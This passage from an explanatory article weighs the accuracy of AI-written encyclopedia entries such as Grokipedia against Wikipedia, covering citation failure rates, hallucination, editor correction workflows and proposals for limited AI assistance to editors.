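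"Always" is less surprising than it sounds, because one bad citation is enough to fail a text. Suppose each citation has a 67 per cent chance of supporting its statement, as in Gemini 3 Pro's articles. If the citations are independent, the chance that all ten in a text are good is only

0.67¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

Wunsch didn't say how many texts he checked or how often students' own writing fails the same check, so his experience doesn't show how much worse generated text is. The panel also included the head of Pangram Labs, who has an interest in the subject. But when Wiki Education ran the detector on years of old student work, it flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

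In June 2026, Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, said that newer models hallucinate less but that the problem is still "very, very bad", though he gave no figures (Kitson 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He said Wikipedia would not let AI edit articles directly because "you can't really trust it enough".

*Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes a volunteer who had submitted more than 100 corrections to Grokipedia. Readers can propose a change and cite sources for it, but Grok decides whether to accept it. If Grok has mixed up two people, the same model reviews the request to fix the error.

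### The case for AI assistance

Adair gave Grok's writing a D, but he still thinks Wikipedia's editors can learn from it. He thinks AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the web, adds context that Wikipedia often lacks and can make an article more balanced. Wikipedia's article about him has no errors, but he says it dwells on trivial events, underplays bigger ones and contains no criticism of his work. An accuracy check would miss all these faults. He also points out that Wikipedia's editors are overworked.

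Other critics of Grokipedia found things to like. Triedman and Mantzarlis thought its article on the actress Ellen David was more readable than Wikipedia's, which listed her films in one long sentence. The review of the entry on alliterative verse concluded that it would be useful to an ordinary reader if Wikipedia disappeared.

Searching widely turns up obscure details, but also pages about the wrong people. The more pages a system reads about "Bill Adair", the more likely it is that some are about the baseball manager. A detail from a little-known website is also harder for an editor to confirm than one from a newspaper. AI research would therefore save editors time mainly when it came with a source they could open and check, but the agents in the Wiki Live Challenge often got citations wrong.

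Wales suggested a more limited use, in which AI agents would alert editors to news they might otherwise miss about niche subjects. An editor would then read the story and write the update. A false alert would waste some of the editor's time but wouldn't put an error into an article.

The model had more to do in the trial in Wikipedia's Android app, and the descriptions that editors accepted were nearly as good as human-written ones. But a description of a few words is much easier to check than a 5,600-word biography.

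Sanger proposed that Grokipedia list its uncertain points and send them as questions to people who know the subject. This would help when the system detects a conflict between sources. It might not have helped with the merged article, because a system that treats two men as one may not flag anything as uncertain.
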